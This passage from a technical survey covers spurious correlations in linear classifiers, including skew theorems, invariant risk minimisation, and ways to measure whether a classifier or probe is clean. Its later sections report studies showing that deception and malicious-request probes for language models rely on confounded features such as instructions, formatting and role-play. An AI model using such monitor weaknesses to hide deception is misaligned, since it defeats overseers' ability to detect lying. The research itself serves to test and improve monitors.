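The spurious weight also causes no errors on these four points. The minority's score is positive from the start of training, so accuracy stays at 100% even if the correlation reverses. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, an error would require a background value about six times as large as in training, or a much weaker core feature. The constraints allow the larger background value because they restrict the spurious feature only during training.

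Theorem 2 extends the result to any easy task in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples. It concerns the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution in an example's score. For large t, and up to constant factors, this ratio is at most

ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t

and at least

ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M·ln t).

Here M is the highest score that the max-margin classifier gives any training example on its correct side, and c = 2(2M − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero at p = 1/2 and increase with p. The upper bound combines a ceiling on w_sp, like the one in the exact solution, with Soudry and colleagues' proof that the core weights grow logarithmically.

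The factor 1/ln t depends on the step size as well as the data. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for the exponential loss, taking larger steps to compensate for the vanishing gradients improves the convergence rate to ln t/√t. Statistical skew is therefore a much smaller obstacle for an optimiser that takes such steps.

The variance of the majority's features, as well as its size, can pull a linear model towards the majority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) bounds the distance between the best linear regression for all the data and the best one for the majority alone. The bound shrinks as the majority's size and feature variance increase relative to the minority's. Linear regression has a finite best solution, so longer training would not remove this effect.

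### Duplicating the majority

Ordinary data usually have both skews. To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated majority examples, which changes the group sizes but not the max-margin classifier.

They started with 30,000 digit images and made two copies of each, one with a spurious image channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. This control set of 60,000 images had neither skew. They then duplicated majority images until the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. A network trained on the larger set lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set when the spurious feature's strength or its relation to the label changed.

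They repeated the test on CIFAR10 with ten patterns of coloured lines, one for each class. Putting every pattern on each of 5,000 images gave a control set of 50,000 images. Duplicating the images whose pattern matched their class gave a skewed set of 455,000. The network trained on the skewed set was again less robust than the control network. But the control network was not completely robust either, and they suggest that neural networks may also fail for other reasons.

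Both experiments involved training whole networks, so they show that statistical skew matters beyond linear classifiers but don't test Theorem 2 directly. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a linear classifier on the obesity data. They built two sets of 500 examples in which the majority and minority had equally many distinct people, but duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. They trained for up to 10,000 passes through the data, far more than the classifier needed to fit every example. The spurious share of the norm approached its final value near zero very slowly, and more slowly in the set with the 85% majority. Duplicating minority examples to balance the groups would remove this skew, but not any geometric skew.

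### Whether the two skews explain every failure

Nagarajan and colleagues argue from the upper bounds that the two skews likely account for all failures of linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy tasks. If r = 1, the max-margin classifier has no spurious weight. If the groups are also equal in size and have matching core features, the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training.

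Theorem 2 assumes no geometric skew, so neither theorem bounds the weight when training stops early on data with both skews. Real samples also rarely meet the conditions exactly. Even with equal groups, the minority is only half of the data, and r will usually be somewhat below 1. The argument is more convincing for large spurious weights than for weights that are merely nonzero.

According to the paper itself, other failures are likely outside easy tasks, including those that the five constraints exclude. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any conceivable spurious correlations between interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse on unfamiliar distributions than on the training distribution. This does not contradict the theorems, since the core features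 may have shifted, but it means that removing both skews may not be enough in practice.

A spurious feature can also be hard to recognise. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the label, making about 20 of them greenish and the rest bluish. When all the test images were greenish, a network's accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more.

The difference between the blue and green channels explains this. For a bluish photograph, the difference is a slightly dimmed copy of the original picture, and for a greenish one it is the negative of that copy. A linear rule that uses this difference to tell cats from dogs works on the bluish photographs and gives the opposite answer on the greenish ones. The rule's score is then a spurious feature with a minority of about 20 images, which a table of colours and labels would not reveal. Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues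 (2021) show in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* that the group labels in standard benchmarks also do not fully capture the spurious correlations present.

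## Why fitting every training example can rule out invariance

A linear classifier with enough features can fit an example by memorising it, putting weight on random details that no other example shares. This makes the classifier more likely to rely on a spurious feature, because it can use that feature for the majority of examples and memorise the few on which the feature fails.

Suppose that each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and d *noise features*, which are independent standard normal numbers unrelated to the label. Write y for an example's label and δ for its vector of noise features. When d is large, δ has squared length close to d and is almost perpendicular to the noise vectors of other examples. Adding (c/d)·yδ to the weights therefore moves that example's score toward its correct label by about c and hardly changes the other scores. Doing this for k examples takes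 a norm of about c√(k/d), so memorising a given number of examples takes a smaller norm as d grows.

### Memorising the minority

As an invented example, take 1,000 training examples, 10 of them in the minority, with 10,000 noise features. The core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is +10 or −10. Each of these strategies gives every example a score of at least 1 on its correct side:

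| Strategy | Approximate norm |
|---|---|
| Use the core feature alone | 1 |
| Memorise all 1,000 examples | 0.3 |
| Use the spurious feature and memorise the 10 minority examples | 0.12 |

In the last strategy, the spurious weight is 0.1, and memorising raises each minority score from −1 to 1. The noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular, and allowing for their overlaps raises the norm to at most about 0.15.

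The max-margin classifier combines all three strategies. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, its norm would be 0.11, and a majority example would get 0.88 of its score of 1 from the spurious feature, 0.11 from the noise and 0.01 from the core feature. A new minority example has new noise, so memorising the training noise does not help. Its score is about 0.01 − 0.88 = −0.87, give or take 0.07, so the classifier gets it wrong. This is geometric skew if the noise features are counted as core features.

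Sagawa and colleagues proposed this mechanism in their 2020 paper on overparameterization, the use of models larger than needed to fit the training set. Enlarging a model well past that point can raise the error on minority groups even while the average error falls. They observed this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious feature for hair colour.

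In their linear model the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that relies on it must also memorise the examples whose core feature is weak or misleading. The number of such examples grows with the size of the whole training set. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, which can require a much smaller norm. They attribute the effect to how far the majority outnumbers the minority and how strong the spurious feature's signal is relative to its noise. When there are too few noise features to memorise the minority, a classifier can fit those examples better only by relying more on the core feature.

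The average error can fall at the same time because the spurious feature is useful on the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between the test loss and a measure of how much a model relies on the spurious feature, so relying on it can improve performance as long as the distribution stays the same.

### A perfect core feature and fewer weights than examples

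In the model that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, the spurious feature adds real information, and there are more features than training examples. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* proves that the max-margin classifier can fail without either condition. Each input in its model is

x = (Bz, y, δ).

The core feature is the label y. The spurious feature is Bz, where z is ±1 and equals y with probability ρ. The remaining features are standard normal noise, and d now counts all the features, including the core and spurious ones.

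Suppose that k of the n training examples are in the minority. Theorem 1 states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin classifier satisfies B·w_sp > w_core whenever

- n > N₀,
- 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n),
- B > C₂·√(d/k).

The spurious feature then contributes more to the score than the core feature does, so on a new minority example their contributions have a negative sum, w_core − B·w_sp. The noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so accuracy on the minority is at most 50%. This is a much stronger result than showing that the classifier gives the spurious feature a nonzero weight.

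The proof builds a classifier whose noise weights are γ Σ yᵢδᵢ, summed over the minority examples, for some positive γ. Each minority training example's own term in this sum raises its score by γ‖δ‖², or about γd. The other terms are products of independent noise vectors. They average zero, and k of them together have a standard deviation of about γ√(kd). The noise weights add only these random terms to a majority example's score.

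The intended effect on the minority thus grows in proportion to d, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with √d. Their ratio is √(d/k). The worst disturbance among n examples is about √(2 log n) times a typical one, so the ratio must be at least of that order, which gives the condition on d. Raising the minority's scores by a fixed amount takes noise weights with a norm proportional to √(k/d). B must be large to keep the spurious weight small compared with that norm.

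The same result can hold with fewer features than examples. A corollary shows this for d = τn, with τ below 1, when the minority is smaller than both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log(3n)).

In the accompanying experiment, a linear model with 300 features was trained on 1,000 examples, with B = 10. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test set. The model classified every training example correctly, and its final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so optimisation had not stalled. But after 50,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy was under 40%, whereas using the core feature alone would have given 100%. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples whose spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% on the others.

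So a model with fewer weights than examples can fail badly even when one of its features is the label. But the experiment may lie outside the theorem's range, because with roughly 100 minority examples, k is at the limit of n/10, and the condition on d holds only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The failure seems to occur in more cases than the theorem guarantees. The paper attributes the failure to the preference for large margins and proposes losses that favour equal margins instead.

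### How many environments it takes

So far, the only evidence in training that the spurious feature is unreliable has come from the minority examples. The classifier might do better if training also used the source of each example. An *environment* is a source of training data with its own strength of spurious correlation, such as one of several hospitals. If a feature's relation to the label differs between hospitals, that is a reason not to rely on the feature in a new hospital.

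Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds on this idea. It looks for a transformation Φ of the inputs such that a single linear classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every environment. Among the solutions that do this, it chooses the one with the lowest average loss. On a frozen representation, the simplest choice of Φ is a linear map that selects or combines features.

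Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze invariant risk minimization (IRM) in a Gaussian model. For label y, the core features have mean yμ_c and the same variance in every environment. The d_s spurious features have mean yμ_e and variance σ²_e, which both depend on the environment e. The inputs are a linear function of all these features, and there is unlimited data from each of the E training environments. Apart from degenerate cases, the optimal IRM solution is the best clean classifier if and only if E > d_s.

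With fewer environments, IRM can fail to exclude spurious features. Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for positive examples are (2, 1) in one hospital and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the hospitals, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both. The best weight for a Gaussian feature like this is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the sum gets a weight of 3 in both hospitals and meets IRM's requirement. The sum also adds information that reduces the loss, so IRM favors a classifier that uses it.

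A third hospital with means (−1, −1) would reveal the problem, because the best weight for the sum there is −2. No other combination of the two features has the same best weight in all three hospitals. In general, a combination p of the spurious features passes the test if p·μ_e/σ²_e is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and the unknowns are the d_s entries of p and the common value. With d_s or fewer environments, there are more unknowns than equations, so some combination always passes.

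The resulting dependence on spurious features can be strong. When E ≤ d_s, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a solution that satisfies IRM's requirement using only spurious features. It makes fewer errors than the best clean classifier in every training environment where its combined spurious signal is strong enough. They suggest that E may be unlikely to exceed d_s in practice, since complex data such as images can have very many spurious features.

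Even the positive half of the result depends on the model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRM with a linear classifier can fail to find a truly invariant predictor despite unlimited data from infinitely many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear transformation that ignores the spurious features on all but a tiny fraction of the training data. In a new environment whose spurious features are far enough from the training ones, it still gives nearly the same predictions as ordinary training.

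### Two environments and a limited sample

By the count that Rosenfeld and colleagues give, two environments are enough to expose a single spurious feature when data are unlimited. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study this case with a limited sample in many dimensions. Their inputs have the distribution

x ~ N(yμ_c + yθμ_s, σ²I),

where both labels are equally likely, and μ_c and μ_s are the core and spurious directions, which are perpendicular. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. The first environment has N₁ examples with θ₁ = 1, and the second has N₂ examples with a different value, θ₂.

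They measure success by the *robust error*, which is the highest error rate over all values of θ from −1 to 1. At a given θ, a classifier w has the error rate

Q((w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s)/(σ‖w‖)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds t. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, then some θ makes the numerator zero or negative, and the robust error is at least 1/2.

*Interpolation* usually means fitting every training example, but the theorem uses a stricter version that also requires a margin. A classifier separates the data with *normalised margin* γ if y(w·x)/‖w‖ > γσ√d for every training example, where σ√d is roughly the length of x.

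Write N for N₁ + N₂. Theorem 1 assumes that N₁ and N₂ are both above 65, that γ is at most 1/(4√N), and that θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288N₂). For any target error ε > 0, there are then lengths r_c and r_s for μ_c and μ_s, a dimension d > N and a noise level σ for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99/100:

1. *Invariance is attainable.* A particular two-stage algorithm returns a linear classifier with robust error below ε.
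2. *Interpolation is attainable.* The average of yx over the training set separates the data with normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
3. *Interpolation precludes invariance.* If the core and spurious directions are random, any learning rule whose classifier separates the data with normalised margin γ has robust error of at least 1/2.

The third statement applies to any method of choosing w from the training data, not just the max-margin classifier. This includes methods that use environment labels to penalise differences between environments. If the resulting classifier separates the training data with margin γ, its worst-case accuracy is no better than chance.

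### Why each fitted example adds spurious weight

The proof sets σ² = 1/d, so that every noise vector has length close to 1, and considers classifiers w of norm 1. It first shows that only the part of w in the span of the training examples matters. Because μ_c and μ_s have random directions, the training data contain no information about their components in the d − N dimensions outside that span. Any component of w that a learning rule places there is therefore almost perpendicular to μ_c and μ_s when d is large.

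The remaining classifiers have the form w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ. In the theorem's setting, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and the core and spurious signals are weak, with r_c² and r_s² at most of order 1/N. The score of example i is therefore roughly βᵢ, which measures how much the classifier has memorised that example. To separate the data with margin γ, βᵢ must be about γ for a typical example.

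Now let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. Every example carries the core signal, but the spurious signal has strength 1 in the first environment and θ₂ in the second. Ignoring small noise terms,

w·μ_c = r_c²(S₁ + S₂),

w·μ_s = r_s²(S₁ + θ₂S₂).

In the simplest case, θ₂ = 0, the spurious feature is useless in the second environment. A classifier could avoid the feature by learning only from that environment, with S₁ = 0, but fitting the first environment's examples requires S₁ to be at least about N₁γ. Each of those examples adds some of μ_s to w. S₂ cannot exceed about √(2N₂), because w has norm 1. Therefore, if r_s is large enough compared with r_c, w·μ_s must be larger than w·μ_c.

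When θ₂ is negative, the second environment can cancel some of the spurious weight, but at most about |θ₂|√(2N₂). The theorem's lower limit on θ₂ keeps this amount too small to cancel all of it. The full proof replaces these rough estimates with a bound from convex duality, which shows that S₁ + θ₂S₂ is at least N₁γ/4.

### An invariant classifier that no rule can find

In this model, the classifier w = μ_c ignores the spurious feature, and when ε is below 1/(100N), it fits the whole training set with probability above 99/100. Wald and colleagues show that no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from other classifiers that separate the data with a similar or larger margin. The directions are random in the theorem because, if μ_c were fixed, a rule that always returned it would succeed without looking at the data. In practice, someone who already knows which directions of a frozen representation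 are spurious can likewise avoid the problem by excluding them.

The theorem shows that hard cases exist for every choice of γ, but a given dataset need not be one of them. The proof fixes the margin, the sample sizes and θ₂ first, then chooses the signal strengths, dimension and noise to make interpolation fail. It takes the dimension d to be at least of order N², which is about 23 million for a training set the size of Waterbirds, while frozen encoders usually produce hundreds or thousands of features.

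The core feature is also imperfect in this model, because noise can push an example to the wrong side. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* points out that the most accurate classifier on the training distribution therefore uses the spurious feature too, as in the model of Sagawa and colleagues. But the spurious feature's extra information does not explain the result, since the two-stage algorithm succeeds on the same data.

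### Learning in two stages

The two-stage algorithm starts by splitting each environment's data in half. In the first stage, it uses one half to compute a separate classifier for each environment, w₁ and w₂, by averaging yx. In the second, it uses the other half to combine them into

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂.

It chooses v₁ and v₂ to make the scores on the correct side as high as possible while requiring positive examples to have the same average score in both environments. The larger of |v₁| and |v₂| must be 1, which fixes the scale.

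With unlimited data, the constraint becomes v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, so the spurious parts of the two classifiers cancel. For example, if θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the solution is w₂ − 0.5w₁. Its spurious part is 0.5μ_s − 0.5μ_s = 0, while half of μ_c remains. With limited data the cancellation is approximate, but Wald and colleagues prove that the robust error still falls below the target if the samples and signals are large enough and the environments differ enough.

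The algorithm avoids the impossibility result because it imposes invariance only in the second stage, where it uses new examples and has just two numbers left to choose. Two numbers are too few to memorise those examples, so the differences between the environments remain visible.

The theorem rules out fitting every training example with a large margin, but the classifier may still label them all correctly. When θ₂ = 0 and d is very large, the second stage relies almost entirely on w₂. The first environment's examples are then effectively unseen data for the classifier, so it misclassifies each one with probability at most about ε. If ε is far below 1/N, it probably classifies the whole training set correctly, but with a normalised margin below γ.

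### Simulations and Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues simulated the model with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and a spurious signal twice as strong as the core signal. With the constants in its proof, the theorem applies at these sample sizes only when the spurious signal is at least about six times as strong as the core signal.

The experiments compared a two-stage algorithm with ordinary training and with five methods meant to produce invariant or robust classifiers, including IRM. In low dimensions, these five methods had a much lower robust error than ordinary training. As the dimension d grew, they began to fit every training example and their advantage disappeared. IRM ended up almost identical to ordinary training. The two-stage algorithm did not fit every training example, and it learned robust classifiers as d grew.

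The practical version of IRM adds a penalty on the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the classifier on top of Φ. Once every training example has a large score on its correct side, this gradient and the penalty are close to zero in all environments, whether or not the classifier uses the spurious feature. The penalty therefore no longer favours invariance. Wald and colleagues prove that on separable data the penalty even favours large margins.

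Their Waterbirds experiment, like that of Sagawa and colleagues, fitted a logistic regression to random features from a frozen encoder. The aim was to equalize the false negative rate, the share of positive examples labeled negative, across land and water backgrounds. With a single classifier, penalizing the gap between the two rates reduced it as long as the classifier could not fit the whole training set. Once there were about 1,000 random features, the classifier could fit the whole set, and the penalty no longer reduced the gap.

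The two-stage version trained one classifier for each background and applied the penalty only when combining them. The penalty then reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of random features. The experiment supports the claim that penalties fail once a classifier can fit every training example. It is weaker evidence that two-stage training produces an invariant classifier on real features, because most of the gap remained and both stages used the same images, while the theoretical guarantee relies on new data.

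## Measuring whether a trained classifier is clean

In the examples so far, we could read w_sp directly. In a real representation, nobody knows which coordinates are spurious, and we can tell little from individual weights. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, u₁ = z_core + z_sp and u₂ = z_core − z_sp. A classifier with weights (1/2, 1/2) is clean because its score is z_core, even though both weights are nonzero. If the weights are (1, 0), the score is z_core + z_sp, so the classifier uses the background despite having a zero weight.

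A definition that works in any coordinates starts from the input. Let x′ be the image x with only its background changed. The score then changes by

w·(h(x′) − h(x)),

and a clean classifier keeps this at zero for every image. Researchers can rarely make such an edit exactly. Training a probe to find the background's direction is not a safe substitute, because by Lemma 3.1 the probe may itself use the bird. Most measurements therefore compare accuracies instead.

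### Accuracy on groups

Computing worst-group accuracy requires only test examples with known labels and backgrounds. But as earlier sections showed, it can be low for reasons other than the background, and it can be perfect even when w_sp is not zero.

It also depends on choosing the right groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, find that averaging over a mixed test set can make harmful spurious correlations look rare. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data, but they find that this pattern often comes from the averaging. Their search method picked out coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the unfamiliar test data, on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse.

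### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues allow for the difficulty of the minority groups by comparing a classifier f with a clean one. Their *spuriousness score* is

|1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc_clean(minority)|,

where each accuracy covers both minority groups together. If f classifies 60% of the minority correctly and the clean classifier 80%, the score is |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25, so f has lost a quarter of the accuracy that a clean classifier would have. For a probe, the task label and the concept swap roles.

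To obtain the clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues train on a subset of the data in which the concept takes a single value. One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. They keep only the examples without negation words, so negation cannot help separate the classes in this subset.

The subset used to train the reference classifier can be small or lopsided. In Waterbirds, keeping only land backgrounds would leave 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, and keeping only water backgrounds would leave 1,241 images, about a quarter of the training set. A reference classifier trained on so little data may do badly on the minority for reasons unrelated to the background, in which case the score makes f look cleaner than it is. Half of the test groups also have a background that is absent from the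 reference classifier's training data.

The reference classifier itself may not be clean. If a spurious feature has the same value c in every training example, it acts as a second intercept. The gradient on its weight is always c times the gradient on the intercept b, so gradient descent from zero ends with w_sp = c·b. Changing the feature at test time then shifts the score unless b is zero. Centring the features on the training subset prevents this by making c zero.

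In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues instead trained a clean classifier on data in which concept and label were uncorrelated. These data include both values of the concept, but the example of the four blurry and unmistakable birds shows that equal frequencies do not guarantee a clean classifier either.

Even with a perfect reference, a score of zero means only that f matches the clean classifier's accuracy on the minority. In the four-point square, a classifier with a nonzero spurious weight would score zero. The absolute value can also mislead. If the reference accuracy is 80%, classifiers with accuracies of 88% and 72% both score 0.1.

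### Changing the concept in the input

Kumar and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset in which they could edit the spurious concept. Each sentence consists of either ten number words, such as "seven", or ten other words, and the task is to tell the two kinds apart. The spurious concept is length, which they introduce by adding the word "pad" ten times to sentences with number words. Their second measure, *ΔProb*, is the change in the classifier's predicted probability when they change the concept in a sentence, here by adding or removing the padding.

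The encoder for this dataset adds up fixed word vectors, so padding shifts every sentence's features by the same vector v and a linear classifier's score by w·v. Measuring this change in score is about as close as an experiment can get to directly measuring the classifier's weight on the spurious feature.

The spuriousness score, which requires no editing, correlated fairly well with ΔProb, at 0.83 when 10% of the labels were randomly flipped and 0.95 when 30% were. But each correlation was calculated from just six data points (reported p-values 0.04 and 0.003), and Kumar and colleagues could make the comparison only on synthetic text.

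A weakness of ΔProb is that it can shrink as the weights grow, even if no prediction changes, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. On the square with spurious values of ±1, changing the background of a majority example lowers the score of a classifier with weights (1, 0.1) from 1.1 to 0.9 and its probability from 0.750 to 0.711, a ΔProb of 0.039. Multiplying both weights by 10, as longer training might, leaves every prediction the same, but the same edit then lowers the score from 11 to 9 and the probability by only 0.0001. Dividing the change in score by ‖w‖ would give the same value for both classifiers.

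The larger obstacle is making the edit, because nobody can change the gender of a tweet's author while leaving everything else in the tweet as it would have been. *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen et al., 2025) automates the edit for images. The method alters an image to change one classifier's output, then checks whether a second classifier's output also changes. It detected deliberately planted spurious correlations. However, it relies on the first classifier to define the concept, so if a background classifier also uses the bird, edits that change its output may change the bird too.

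### Why a probe's accuracy is not enough

When the representation is frozen, a probe's accuracy at predicting a concept can't show whether the main classifier uses that concept, though high accuracy is often taken as a sign that it does. The probe's only input is z, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the main classifier's weights. It would be the same for a clean classifier and for one that uses only the background.

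A probe can predict a concept with high accuracy even when the representation contains no features of that concept. Suppose the representation contains only task features, which predict the task label perfectly, and the concept agrees with the label in 80% of examples. A probe can then predict the concept with 80% accuracy by predicting the label. Kumar and colleagues observed this effect with encoders trained not to use the concept. Probe accuracy was near 50% when concept and label were uncorrelated, and rose with the correlation. In another experiment, where the representation did contain the concept, accuracy started at about 94.5% and also rose with the correlation.

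Testing the probe on data without the correlation helps with this second problem. Izmailov and colleagues take a similar precaution when they retrain the last layer on data without the spurious correlation to measure how much information about core features a representation contains. But the result describes the representation, not how a particular classifier uses it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a related gap in language models between how well deception could be detected from a model's internal state and how well it could be controlled.

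### Making two features conflict

Another way to find out which feature a classifier uses is to train it on data where two features always agree and test it on data where they disagree. A set of experiments from 2026 did this on a large scale with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In one case, the classifier was trained on Spanish code and English prose, then tested on Spanish prose and English code. The way it sorted the test texts showed whether it had learned to tell Spanish from English or code from prose.

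The experiments covered 37 two-valued features, including language, tone, writing in capitals, harmful advice and lying. These formed 663 usable pairs, each tested with the correlation in both directions. There were three kinds of classifier:

- a fine-tuned model, with all its weights trained to answer which of two categories a passage belonged to;
- a linear probe on the frozen model's activations (its internal feature vectors), averaged over the passage;
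- a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

A single strength score, much like a chess rating, could summarise each feature's success. Scores fitted to the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. However, the two methods ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.63 between fine-tuning and the averaged probe. In three other models, the fine-tuning ranking correlated more strongly with the ranking from a last-token probe (0.86 to 0.89) than with the ranking from an averaged probe (0.65 to 0.71).

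A short calculation explains what the averaged probe does. Suppose that feature A moves the activations by +a or −a from some midpoint, and feature B by +b or −b. In training the two agree, so the class averages lie at a + b and −(a + b), and a strongly regularised probe points roughly along a + b. A test passage on which they conflict lies at a − b, and its score is

(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

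The probe relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. The training data here has no minority examples, so nothing in it indicates which feature is the core one.

This matters for safety because lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest features. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, multiplied the odds in its favour by only about 1.25 on average for the probe, compared with about 40 for fine-tuning. It changed the winner in one of 663 probe contests. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also usually helped fine-tuning but barely affected the averaged probe.

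These results are preliminary. Language models wrote and labelled most of the texts, and an AI system did much of the work. The researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

### Probes that monitor language models

Developers hope to use probes to detect when language models lie or receive malicious requests, but several recent studies suggest that existing probes rely on confounded features. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious requests learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed comparably. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, found that published deception probes often raised false alarms on honest uses of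 false or deceptive text, such as sarcasm, an actor's rehearsal and translation.

Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models that a system prompt had told to answer either honestly or falsely. He scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. For the largest model, the probe scored about 1.0 on ordinary text but averaged 0.485 on text the model wrote in eight styles, such as pirate speech.

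A probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. Only part of this recovery came from the new data, because the second experiment also used a different layer of the network, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921.

Another check used examples where the model was instructed to lie but answered correctly anyway. The probe detected these almost as well as successful lies, with an AUROC of 0.998 for the correct answers and 1.000 for the lies. It was therefore responding to the model's instructions, or perhaps to an intention to deceive, rather than to whether the answer was false.

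The most systematic conflict tests are in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). They retrained eight earlier linear probes, one of them in two versions, and tested whether each tracked truth or something that usually accompanies it. In the compliance test, for example, a model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The likelihood test makes false answers more probable than true ones, and the persona test gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief.

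They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of characters such as a flat-earther. At first only the false answers came with a role-playing prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. A stricter version placed true and false answers after the same role-playing prompt. The results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where higher means that the probe ranks true answers above false ones:

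| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
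| New probe, with true answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier versions scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which is below chance. They tended to rank obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. The other version scored 0.956 but got every comparison in the persona test wrong.

The new probe's training data included questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer falsely. These questions supplied the missing minority examples, which were true answers that were both disobedient and unlikely. The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on role-played answers is better evidence, because its training data contained no role-played characters.

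Passing all three confounder tests does not show that a probe is clean. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed them almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-playing prompt. It was probably relying on another feature that none of the three tests isolated.

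## Removing a concept with a trained probe

When a probe relies on the wrong features, its accuracy is misleading. The consequences are worse when researchers use the probe to edit the representation, as several popular methods do to try to remove a concept. For example, to remove the gender of a tweet's author, these methods train a probe to find where gender is in the representation. They aim to produce features that no longer carry gender, so that no classifier trained on them can use it.

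### Iterative null-space projection

One such method is *iterative null-space projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the features z. Let ŵ be its weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Replace every z with z − (ŵ·z)ŵ. This sets the component of z along ŵ to zero, so the probe gives every example the same score.
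3. Train a new probe on the projected features and repeat, until no probe beats the rule of always guessing the more common value.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because other directions usually still predict the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex and training starts from zero weights, each new probe is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so each round removes one more dimension.

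"Null It Out" tests iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word vectors. A linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, since INLP removes only the information that linear classifiers can use. To make a classifier ignore gender, the paper freezes the encoder, projects its output and then refits the last layer on the projected features.

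### The probe's direction is partly a task direction

The probe in step 1 is a linear classifier, so Lemma 3.1 applies to it. The probe can put weight on task features it does not need, and the projection then also removes part of those features.

The four points from the earlier section show what this does. Let the first coordinate now be the concept (gender) and the second the task (profession). The max-margin probe for gender is (0.4, 0.3), which has the direction ŵ = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting it out moves the points as follows:

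| Point | Gender | Profession | Component along ŵ | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | + | + | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (4, −2) | + | − | 2 | (2.4, −3.2) |
| (−1, −2) | − | − | −2 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−4, 2) | − | + | −2 | (−2.4, 3.2) |
| (4, 2), not in training | + | + | 4.4 | (0.48, −0.64) |

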